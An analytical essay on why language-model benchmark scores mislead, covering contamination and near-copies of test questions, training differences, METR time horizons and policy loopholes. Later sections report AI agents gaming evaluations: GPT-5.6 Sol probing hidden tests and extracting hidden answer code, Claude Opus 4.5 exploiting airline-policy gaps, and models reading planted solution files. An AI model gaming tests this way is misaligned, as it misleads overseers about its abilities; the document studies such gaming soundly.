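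Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to come from differences in how models were prepared for them. This supports the earlier study, because a lead on one benchmark that often vanishes on others is at least partly specific to that test.

Agreement alone doesn't prove that the new rankings are better, though. Users would want a ranking to show if one developer had worked hard on mathematics and another on medicine, but heavy training might erase such specialisms and leave only a general capacity to learn. A single statistical factor, which rises with computing power, accounts for 86 percent of the variation in scores after equal training, up from 70 percent before. The researchers also dropped six benchmarks because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve, so the remaining benchmarks suit the method.

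Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that the new rankings reflect the models themselves and not just the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning the models, they measured how well each one predicted text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. For base models, the ranking on this measure agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78). The agreement was weaker for instruction-tuned models (τ = 0.51), probably because instruction tuning makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

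The method is also hard to use on many leading models. Some companies make it difficult for outsiders to fine-tune their models, and many benchmarks no longer come with training questions.

### Newer models

By 2026, MMLU was no longer useful for comparing the best models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several had passed 90 percent, and that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without an MMLU score. Developers now report results on harder tests, but training on the kind of task a test uses can affect those scores too. In the 2025 study, newer models led by 1.4 points on GPQA, a difficult science benchmark with restricted access to its questions, but the lead fell to 0.2 points after equal training.

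Recent studies disagree about how consistent rankings are across benchmarks when researchers test models as released. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) finds a general ability component to which all 133 of its benchmarks contribute in the same direction. Its models range from small, old ones to the leaders, and such a wide range makes general ability stand out. *Messier* (2026) covers benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and finds that the largest shared component explains only 25 to 34 percent of the variation in rankings. Neither result separates differences in skill from differences in preparation.

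Training every model on the same data makes a comparison fair only if the data suits them all equally. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that the result depends on the training data. When they fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several collections, its accuracy on 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

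Wang and Heckel therefore tried a method that needs almost no training data. The model first learns the expected format from a single problem and its correct answer. It then answers the benchmark's questions repeatedly, without being given the correct answers, and is rewarded for whichever answer it gives most often. To check that the models weren't merely adapting to particular questions, they trained them on half of the MATH problems and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was almost the same on both halves.

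The researchers applied this to a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and to versions that various teams had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. Those versions had led the base model by an average of 27 points, but afterwards the lead almost disappeared. The original scores came from published papers, so differences in testing may account for part of the change. This is better evidence than the GSM8K result that a lead came mostly from familiarity with the kind of task, because a model can't learn much new mathematics from its own most common answers. One version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept an advantage. It had learned from the output of a stronger model, which may have taught it something the base model didn't have.

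The evidence for the latest models comes from changing the test instead of the training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes "benchmaxxing", which means optimising a model for a benchmark without using its test questions, from leaks of those questions. It reports results on 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and on slightly altered versions with different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8 percent of the original tasks and 62.5 percent of the altered ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent.

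Both models kept more than four-fifths of their scores on the altered tasks, so most of what they could do on the original tasks carried over. Kimi stayed ahead, though by 5.5 points instead of 8. The drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points probably overestimate the test-specific part of the scores, because the alterations may have made some tasks harder. A model with no special preparation for DeepSWE might also have lost a few points, but we can't tell how many without results from such a model.

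## Language models trained on near-copies of test questions

In an earlier study, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a new test meant to closely match GSM8K, the benchmark of school word problems. The study included two models that could not have been trained for GSM8K.

Human writers looked at three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that took the same number of steps. Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI threw out problems that two people had answered differently. They discarded more until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, which left 1,205 problems. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.1 old problems and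 4.4 new ones, so the new test was perhaps slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, did about equally well on both tests, but they solve so few word problems that a difference in difficulty might not show.

Some newer models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, while the leading models of the time did about as well on both tests. Every model could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of it, about as much as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters. Even if Phi-2 had memorised some of GSM8K, most of its score reflected an ability to solve such problems.

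Memorised questions explain only part of the drops. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has seen in training. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's questions tended to drop more, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model with extra training in mathematics, had one of the largest drops even though it gave the questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had trained on a few GSM8K questions but hardly dropped. The researchers suspect that some developers had collected training data similar to GSM8K, or had released whichever version of a model did best on it.

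Leaks have since become more blatant. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a recent model from Baidu, answered a test question and then went on to write out other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 80 percent of GSM8K this way. When the researchers marked all of those questions wrong, its GSM8K score fell from 91 to 17 percent. But the lower score would reflect the model's skill only if it couldn't have solved any question it had memorised. The same figures imply that it answered about 86 percent of the other questions correctly, compared with 92 percent of those it could recite. This small difference doesn't show that the model can solve new questions, since it may have trained on the other questions too. Its score on a fresh test like GSM1k would be better evidence.

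### How far a gain carries over

GSM1k imitates GSM8K so closely that a model could do well on both by learning to solve that one kind of problem. To detect narrow learning as well as memorisation, researchers need to look for a gain at three levels:

- **Same question:** the model improves on the questions it trained on, including reworded versions of them.
- **Same benchmark:** it also improves on other questions from that benchmark.
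- **Related benchmark:** it also improves on a different benchmark that calls for the same skill.

If training on a near-copy of a test question improves a model's score only on that question, the gain is mostly memorisation. If the gain extends to the rest of the benchmark, the model has learned something, but the gain may still be specific to that test. A gain on a related benchmark is evidence that some of it is transferable. People who argue about whether models "generalise" often have different levels of transfer in mind. In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, shash42 complains that the word changes meaning every time someone uses it.

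Training on the answer to a test question can raise a model's score even on a reworded version of that question. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, demonstrated this with 2,048 programming tasks. Each task offered four values, and an arbitrary private list determined which one was right, so skill couldn't help and any gain from seeing the answers had to come from recall. Singh trained two copies of a model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, so that for every task one copy had seen the answer and the other hadn't. Averaged over two models and two programming languages, seeing the answer raised accuracy by 6.3 points. The gain was still 6.3 points after Singh reworded the tasks, and about 4 points when Singh restructured them instead.

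Auditors who look for leaked questions by comparing a model's scores on the original wording and on paraphrases can miss a leak. In *CleanScore* (2026), researchers deliberately leaked 100 questions to each of four small models. One model improved by 18 points on the leaked questions relative to a control group. Yet it scored about 3 points higher on paraphrases it had never seen than on the original wording, so a paraphrase check would not have revealed the leak.

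### Near-copies in Olmo 3's training data

Near-copies can also get into training data by accident. The short Python exercises in the MBPP benchmark call for functions that programmers have written many times, such as one that reverses the vowels in a word. Developers usually try to remove test questions by searching for long runs of matching words, often 13 in a row, but this easily misses questions that have been rewritten or translated.

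Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for near-copies in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. They searched a 1 percent sample of the text from its general training and all of the data from its later tuning. An embedding model turned each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity between a test question with vector a and a training text with vector b is the cosine of the angle between them:

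similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers then had a language model judge which of the most similar texts were near-copies.

They found near-copies of every question in MBPP and of 76 percent of those in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. One MBPP exercise asks for a Python function that calculates the volume of a sphere, and its near-copy is a similar function in another programming language. (The near-copy has a bug. It divides 4 by 3 as whole numbers, which gives 1.)

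How worrying these figures are depends on what counts as a near-copy. When the researchers sorted the CodeForces matches by type, 63 percent were different problems that the same algorithm solves, and only a quarter were restatements or paraphrases. A student who recognises that a method learned on one problem solves another has learned what the exercise was meant to teach, so it seems harsh to call the same-algorithm matches contamination. But the search covered little of the general training text, and the language model used to judge the matches missed some near-copies, so a full search would probably find more.

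Olmo 3's data for the last stage of training also contained exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. During that stage, the model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4 to 32.9 percent. The researchers think the copies probably caused that rise, although the stage also included many other problems. They found no copies in the data for the stage before, when the score rose from 18 to 28.4 percent, and they attribute that earlier rise to better reasoning.

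### Training on half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark's questions to see how copies of test questions affect a score. They did this with exact copies and again with near-copies they had generated. Each time, they tested the model on that half, on the unseen half and on a related benchmark.

One of the benchmarks was MuSR, whose murder mysteries require the model to identify which of two suspects is guilty. Each story is based on a logic tree containing the suspects' means, motive and opportunity, so the researchers could control how much a near-copy differed from the original. The closest near-copies were new stories based on the same tree, and the most distant were new stories in which every fact about the innocent suspect had also changed.

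The table shows the change in accuracy after training, in percentage points. The related benchmarks were TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval (another set of Python exercises) for MBPP.

| Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, most distant near-copies | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
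| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, near-copies | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

Training on exact copies of some MuSR questions raised accuracy from 66 percent to about 88 percent on those questions and 87 percent on unseen ones. Hardly any of the gain came from remembering particular mysteries, because the model had learned how to solve MuSR mysteries in general. But it got no better at TrueDetective's detective stories. The researchers call this pattern "shallow generalization". Training on the texts in Olmo's data most similar to MuSR, none of which were near-copies, barely changed the score, so a shared topic wasn't enough to produce the pattern.

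Some of what the model learned came from the stronger model that wrote the worked solutions it trained on. It scored 86 to 87 percent when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the solutions, but only 81 to 83 percent when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini did. The improvement doesn't seem to have hurt the model's other abilities, because scores on six general benchmarks changed by less than 1.5 points.

The ZebraLogic results were less clear. Training on exact copies raised accuracy on both halves, but near-copies barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on each half. Olmo had also been trained on many of the "unseen" puzzles before the experiment.

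On MBPP, training on exact copies helped mostly on the half of the questions the model had seen, which looks like memorisation. Near-copies helped about equally on both halves and also raised the HumanEval score from 55 to 67 percent. They came with alternative programs and a comment above each line of code, so they may have taught the model more about Python than the original answers did. With only about 210 questions in each half, the gains of 7 and 9 points on MBPP could be due to chance. The HumanEval gain is a little over twice its standard error, so chance is a less likely explanation. But Olmo's earlier training data contained near-copies of every MBPP question, and a model that had never seen any might respond differently.

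Training on exact copies of test questions can lead to memorisation alone, though MuSR shows that it doesn't always. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, researchers mixed copies of the MATH test into the general training text of models with up to 344 million parameters, and attributed the resulting gains to superficial memorisation. Olmo 3 learned more from the MuSR copies, possibly because it has 7 billion parameters and was trained on worked solutions at a later stage.

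### A more realistic dose

Real training data contain a much smaller share of near-copies than these experiments used, so Spiesberger and colleagues also estimated a realistic share. Among the 0.1 percent of training texts most similar to an MBPP question, 40 percent were near-copies, which works out to four near-copies of each question in every 10,000 training texts.

They applied this rate to MuSR because Olmo's tuning data contained no near-copies of its questions that could confuse the results. They took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with four near-copies of each of 125 MuSR questions. In another version, they used four exact copies of each question instead. They then trained three base models on each set for ten passes. The table shows the models' accuracy on MuSR after this training, in percent.

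| Model | Half | No copies | Near-copies | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Unseen | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Unseen | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Unseen | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

In all three models, training on near-copies raised accuracy on unseen questions by 10 to 11 points. After training on exact copies, Qwen3.5 answered all the seen questions correctly, 37.7 points better than without copies, and did 11.7 points better on unseen ones. Memorisation therefore does not explain the whole improvement, since about a third of it carried over to the rest of the benchmark.

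The Olmo result is less secure. After five passes through the data, training on near-copies had made no difference to accuracy on unseen questions. Over the next five passes, accuracy rose by 5.9 points with near-copies and fell by 6.4 points without them, so more than half of the final lead came from the decline of the model trained without near-copies. That model ended up barely above 50 percent, the accuracy expected from guessing between two suspects.

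The rate of near-copies is also more realistic for MBPP than for MuSR. Programmers often write the same simple exercises independently, but few people write murder mysteries from logic trees, and the researchers found no natural near-copies of MuSR in Olmo's data. The experiment is good evidence that near-copies at this rate can inflate scores on a benchmark's other questions, but it doesn't show that any published MuSR score is inflated.

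### Was the related test too hard?

Olmo 3 got about 28 percent on TrueDetective, which is close to guessing. A model could get much better at detective puzzles and still fail a test that is far too hard for it. TrueDetective is also small, so each score has a standard error of about 3.3 points, and a gain of less than about 9 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. The MuSR result makes a large carry-over to TrueDetective unlikely, but it can't rule out a modest one, or a real improvement that only an easier test would show. Qwen3 8B did improve modestly on TrueDetective after training on near-copies of MuSR.

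ARC was a poor partner for ZebraLogic for a different reason. Olmo got about half of ARC's questions right, so it had room to improve, but ARC tests school science, which practice at logic puzzles shouldn't help much with. HumanEval was the only one of the three that was both closely related to its partner and easy enough for Olmo to improve on. Olmo's HumanEval score rose after training on near-copies but not after training on exact copies.

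The evidence that models learned only narrowly is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that their related benchmarks were imperfect and that a flat score on them is only weak evidence against transfer. They recommend that developers report, alongside each main benchmark, a related one on which the model already scores well above chance.

They also worry that readers will take the study as proof that models' abilities are fake and become complacent about the effects of AI. They consider benchmark gains "partially shallow" but not "illusory". Their results support this, since a model that solves unseen mysteries has gained a real, if narrow, ability.

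### How much does narrow learning matter?

Narrow learning might be enough for most people, because if developers train a model on nearly every kind of task that people want done, its users will rarely find one it can't do. Whether this would work depends partly on how much a model's abilities have in common.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a "deep" world, in which a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at very different tasks, and a "contingent" world, in which the abilities are separate and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. In Epoch AI's data, which run to about late 2025, one general component accounted for about half of the variation in scores. A second, much weaker component set Claude models apart, mainly because they were good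 at agent tasks. The article treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic, which makes Claude, had concentrated on such tasks. Developers in a contingent world could keep raising every score, but they would have to work on each ability separately.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh (2025) thought that developers' efforts to teach models separate skills counted against the idea that human-level AI was close. Companies were building practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. Dwarkesh argued that this work was pointless if models would soon be able to learn on the job, and that if they wouldn't, human-level AI was not imminent. But teaching skills one at a time could be worthwhile even if models will learn by themselves in a few years, because customers want the work done now.

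*AI in 2025* (2025) guesses that real general capability might account for a quarter of apparent progress, and that hidden contamination, optimising for benchmarks and optimising for a few useful tasks might account for a quarter each. The author had little confidence in these numbers, which predate the advances of 2026. If they were right, a customer who needed those few useful tasks would benefit from half of the apparent progress, since both the general capability and the optimisation for those tasks would help.

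Spiesberger and colleagues accept that the case for broad coverage is a valid objection to their concerns, but they make two replies. First, the standard theory of machine learning assumes that test questions played no part in training, so developers who rely on covering everything should openly acknowledge that they have departed from that theory. Second, even a model that fills the gaps between familiar examples perfectly may not perform as well on tasks that are truly unfamiliar.

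Suppose a model succeeds at 90 percent of familiar tasks and 50 percent of unfamiliar ones, and a benchmark contains only familiar tasks. Someone whose work is 95 percent familiar to the model will see it succeed 88 percent of the time, so the benchmark score of 90 percent is a good guide. Someone whose work is only 60 percent familiar will see it succeed 74 percent of the time. That person may not know which tasks are unfamiliar to the model, and therefore which answers to check.

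## GPT-5.6 Sol: how the treatment of cheating changes the score

Besides seeing near-copies of test questions before a test, AI agents can look for the answers during it. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and caught it cheating more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. Depending on how the cheating was counted, the model had an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours or over 270 hours.

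### Turning success rates into hours

METR reports such results as a "time horizon", a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They wanted a measure that was easier to relate to real work than the percentage of tasks a model completes. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert.

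The researchers began with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some took people a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and making a financial program run 30 times faster took eight hours. Software scored the attempts. The researchers timed professionals with about five years' experience on average, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of a task. For 21 tasks, they estimated the length themselves because they had no suitable timings.

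They then fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures. Slightly rearranged, it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a human t hours, h is its time horizon, and β is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task, 50% for a two-hour task and 20% for an eight-hour task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 1.

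METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these hours measure a task's difficulty, though people often misread them as the time a model spends working, and that models usually finish several times faster than people. The human times also come from people new to each project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some repairs to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its regular maintainers.

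Increasing a time horizon by the same factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### Three results for one model

GPT-5.6 Sol took a version of the test with 228 tasks. METR normally runs a model six times on each task. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them and decide whether to change the score.

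METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task disallows. An exploit can therefore be cheating even if the instructions never mentioned it. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used for scoring. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

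METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement of the model's abilities. The highest is about 24 times the lowest. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a 24-fold increase would take more than two and a half years.

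Other sources of error are smaller. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for errors in the human times. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Even METR's usual rule gives a wide interval, because the test has few tasks hard enough for recent models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had to guess the human times for long tasks more often than for short ones. Cotra puts the horizon of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

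### What each rule assumes

A small invented example shows how the rules produce such different answers. A model makes ten attempts at tasks of each of four lengths.

| Task length | Solved honestly | Failed honestly | Cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 hours | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 64 hours | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Fitting the curve to these attempts gives a horizon of 6.9 hours if the cheating attempts count as failures, 16 hours if they are excluded and about 600 hours if they count as successes. The last figure is more than nine times the length of the longest task. With the cheating attempts counted as successes, the model succeeds 70 percent of the time at 64 hours, so the 50 percent point comes entirely from extending the curve beyond that length. METR's figure of over 270 hours has the same weakness.

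Users of the score want to know how the 12 cheating attempts would have turned out if cheating had been impossible, and each rule for scoring those attempts is a guess about that outcome.

Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the model would have solved none of them honestly. This underrates the model if it sometimes cheats on tasks it could have done, as some of the Garfield students probably did. GPT-5.6 Sol may do this. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, OpenAI attributed the model's rule-breaking in ordinary coding work partly to "overeagerness to complete the task" and partly to reading instructions too permissively. Either could happen on a task well within a model's abilities. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat. If so, clearer instructions could raise a model's score under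 this rule without making it more capable.

The rule makes more sense for measuring how the model behaves. Someone who delegates a task usually wants it done as asked, and a model that cheats hasn't done that, however capable it is. But METR was mainly testing what the model could do, because it wanted to know whether the model might automate AI research. For that purpose, underestimating the model is more dangerous than overestimating it, and 11.3 hours is best read as a low estimate.

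Counting cheating attempts as successes assumes that a cheat is as good as an honest solution, which is rarely true, even if finding the flaw took skill. Extracting the expected answer works only when the answer is already on the machine, and a company that asks a model to fix a new bug has no such file. Most of what the model gains by cheating is therefore specific to the test. This rule is the most generous of the three because it treats every cheat as proof of an honest solution, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it produced an estimate far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure.

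Dropping the attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on its other attempts at tasks of the same length. In the example, this means solving about five of the 12: one or both of the two at four hours, two of the four at 16 hours and one or two of the six at 64 hours. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, it would have solved fewer, so dropping those attempts makes the score too high, just as leaving weak students out of the results raised schools' averages in Chicago and Texas. The score would be too low if the flaws happened to be in tasks that the model found easy.

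Dropping attempts also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

Each of the three assumptions could be right for some of the attempts. Where practical, it is better to close the loopholes and run those tasks again. If the model in the example then solved four of the 12 (one four-hour task, two 16-hour tasks and one 64-hour task), its horizon would be about 13 hours, which none of the three rules gives. But repairing tasks takes time, and a model may then find another exploit.

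### What METR relied on instead

METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities using scores OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI abilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it would not make fully automated AI research possible.

The benchmark scores are useful even though they came from the developer. Cheating and training on benchmark-like tasks usually raise scores, so if GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead on those benchmarks either, it probably wasn't far ahead in ability. But METR's summary does not give the scores, so readers can't check how close they were.

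The trend is weaker evidence than the benchmark scores because it isn't based on this model, but it does count against the highest estimate, 270 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was about 12 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot. Even at that rate, one would expect a leading model to reach only about 24 hours by late June, less than a tenth of the highest estimate. Flaws in the test are a more likely explanation than a jump that large. But an evaluator who relied on the trend would be slow to accept a jump that was real.

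OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Raising the horizon without cheating

A developer could also raise its model's time horizon within the rules. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, points out that the leading models' horizons stayed between one and four hours that year, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. METR keeps most of its tasks private to stop models from training on them, but their topics are public. Many of those 14 were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. A developer could buy or generate similar problems, train a model on them and expect its horizon to rise.

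A model can have a much longer time horizon without solving many more tasks. One commenter notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75 percent overall and GPT-5 scored 70 percent, yet Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice as long. Because the curve uses a logarithmic time scale, raising the success rate by a few points can add hours to the horizon.

Training on security contests would be teaching to the test, but it should also make a model better at finding weaknesses in software, which is a useful skill. The post says developers probably have reasons other than METR's test to want these skills, and that OpenAI had openly made them a priority for its coding models. It does not accuse developers of training for the test. It objects to people treating the horizon as a measure of AI progress in general, when it mostly measures the skills developers are working hardest on.

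Whether the score is inflated then depends on what it is used for, as it did with arithmetic in Chicago. A company that wants security testing may care about the skills that improved. Someone who wants to predict when AI can do most office work would overestimate its progress, because security and machine learning carry much more weight in METR's test than in most people's jobs.

Narrow coverage can also lower a score. According to the post, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60 percent of the tasks lasting one to two hours, but none of the six lasting two to four hours, most of which were security contests. These failures helped keep its estimated horizon at 59 minutes. The author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training it in cybersecurity for safety reasons. If so, the score understated how well the model did other kinds of software work.

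There is less support for the post's further suspicion that METR's choice of curve practically guarantees an exponential trend. A METR employee replied that other curves produce the same trend and gave an example. ErnestScribbler later found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, even though individual models' horizons changed much more. METR has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with different horizons, so progress is unlikely to have come only from practising a few known types of task. One of the original paper's authors agreed in the comments that the limited number and range of tasks was one of the main reasons people misread or overrate the measure.

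### Longer tasks and newer models

The test that GPT-5.6 Sol took was already becoming too easy for leading models. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

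The open-ended tasks are meant to test judgement, which software can't easily score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. When experts score the work, as in the first task, a model can't get a false success by extracting the right answer from a hidden file. But scoring is also slower and depends more on who does it.

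For some of the newest models, METR has relied on evidence other than a time horizon. In a summary published in November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. It relied mainly on the model's strong performance on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. One task is a small sample of a model's ability, and Anthropic, like OpenAI in June, supplied evidence about its own model.

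## When finding a loophole takes skill

METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ only in how they score exploits, and none reflects how much work it took to find one. That work can be trivial or close to what the test was built to measure. In November 2025, Anthropic described a model that failed test tasks because it had found a loophole in the rules that the scoring didn't account for.

### An airline policy with gaps

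The benchmark was τ²-bench, from the company Sierra, in which an AI agent handles requests from a customer played by another language model. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools for looking up and changing bookings. In the airline section, passengers with basic economy tickets may not change their flights, and refusing such a request is scored as correct.

Claude Opus 4.5 often found a way to help instead. The model's system card, a technical report Anthropic published at its release, describes two. The model noticed that passengers could change cabin on any ticket and could change flights on any ticket above basic economy, so it upgraded the cabin first and then changed the flights. At other times it cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a modification. Neither method broke a stated rule, but the scoring counted both as failures.

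An agent that finds this loophole has read the policy closely and planned several steps ahead, both of which the benchmark is supposed to test. The failures are therefore evidence of at least part of the target skill. But a company also wants an agent to respect the evident purpose of its rules, and the low marks were fair on that point.

Anthropic's accounts differ in emphasis. The system card calls the behaviour a gap between the letter and the spirit of instructions. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, calls the cabin route "insightful (and legitimate)" and an example of creative problem solving. A company launching a product has an obvious reason to prefer this more flattering description. The announcement also says that similar cleverness elsewhere could count as reward hacking, the usual name for an AI system scoring well by exploiting how its work is measured.

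A follow-up test is more informative than either label. When Anthropic reworded the policy to make clear that it was meant to prevent changes by any route, the model stopped using the loopholes. It had apparently been treating whatever the policy didn't forbid as allowed, which is a different fault from ignoring a rule.

It's hard to tell whether it was a fault at all, because the benchmark's maintainers haven't been consistent. Cao reports in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) that the revised version, τ³-bench, accepts the cabin route in one task and rejects it in another, although the same clause governs both. The maintainers had changed the instructions for individual tasks but not the policy.

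Cao searched the airline policy for such gaps and found that they affected seven of the 50 tasks. GPT-5, the strongest of three models tested, passed 64.5 percent of its runs on the other tasks but only 32.1 percent on these seven. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 did only about 5 points worse on the seven. This evidence is thin because each model had only four runs per task. On the seven tasks, GPT-5 passed 9 of 28 runs and Kimi passed 12. But the difference was largest, as one would expect, on the two tasks in which an agent could cancel and rebook, where GPT-5 passed two of eight runs and each of the other models passed six. Cao also found that GPT-5 explored workarounds most often.

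Gaps in a policy can also hurt cautious agents. On two other tasks, the models read a clause about compensation strictly and withheld payment, but the answer key was based on the lenient reading. The three models together passed one of their 24 runs on those tasks.

### How much skill an exploit takes

The airline exploits used the skill the test was meant to measure. If the scoring had rewarded them, a pass would have been good evidence that the model could reason about a policy but poor evidence that it would follow one.

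Other exploits require a valuable skill that the test isn't meant to measure. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) placed text games such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi inside a small simulated file system. They planted ways to win without playing well, including a hidden file with the solution and a bug in the game's code. To use these, a model has to explore files or read code, which are skills many employers value. But winning Wordle by reading the hidden file isn't evidence that the model can work out words from clues.

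Repeated wins through a loophole add little evidence of skill at finding it. In runs of ten Wordle games, models often played several before they found the file, and once they had used it, they almost always used it again. The first win with the file showed that the model could find it, but later wins showed little more than that the model remembered where to look.

Some exploits take almost no skill. *τ*-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, mainly checked whether the bookings ended in the right state. In many tasks the right outcome was no change, so an agent could pass them by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stopped immediately scored 38 percent on the airline tasks. For comparison, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports scores of 54 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, 30 percent for GPT-5 and 10 percent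 for DeepSeek R1, all run with the same general-purpose software.

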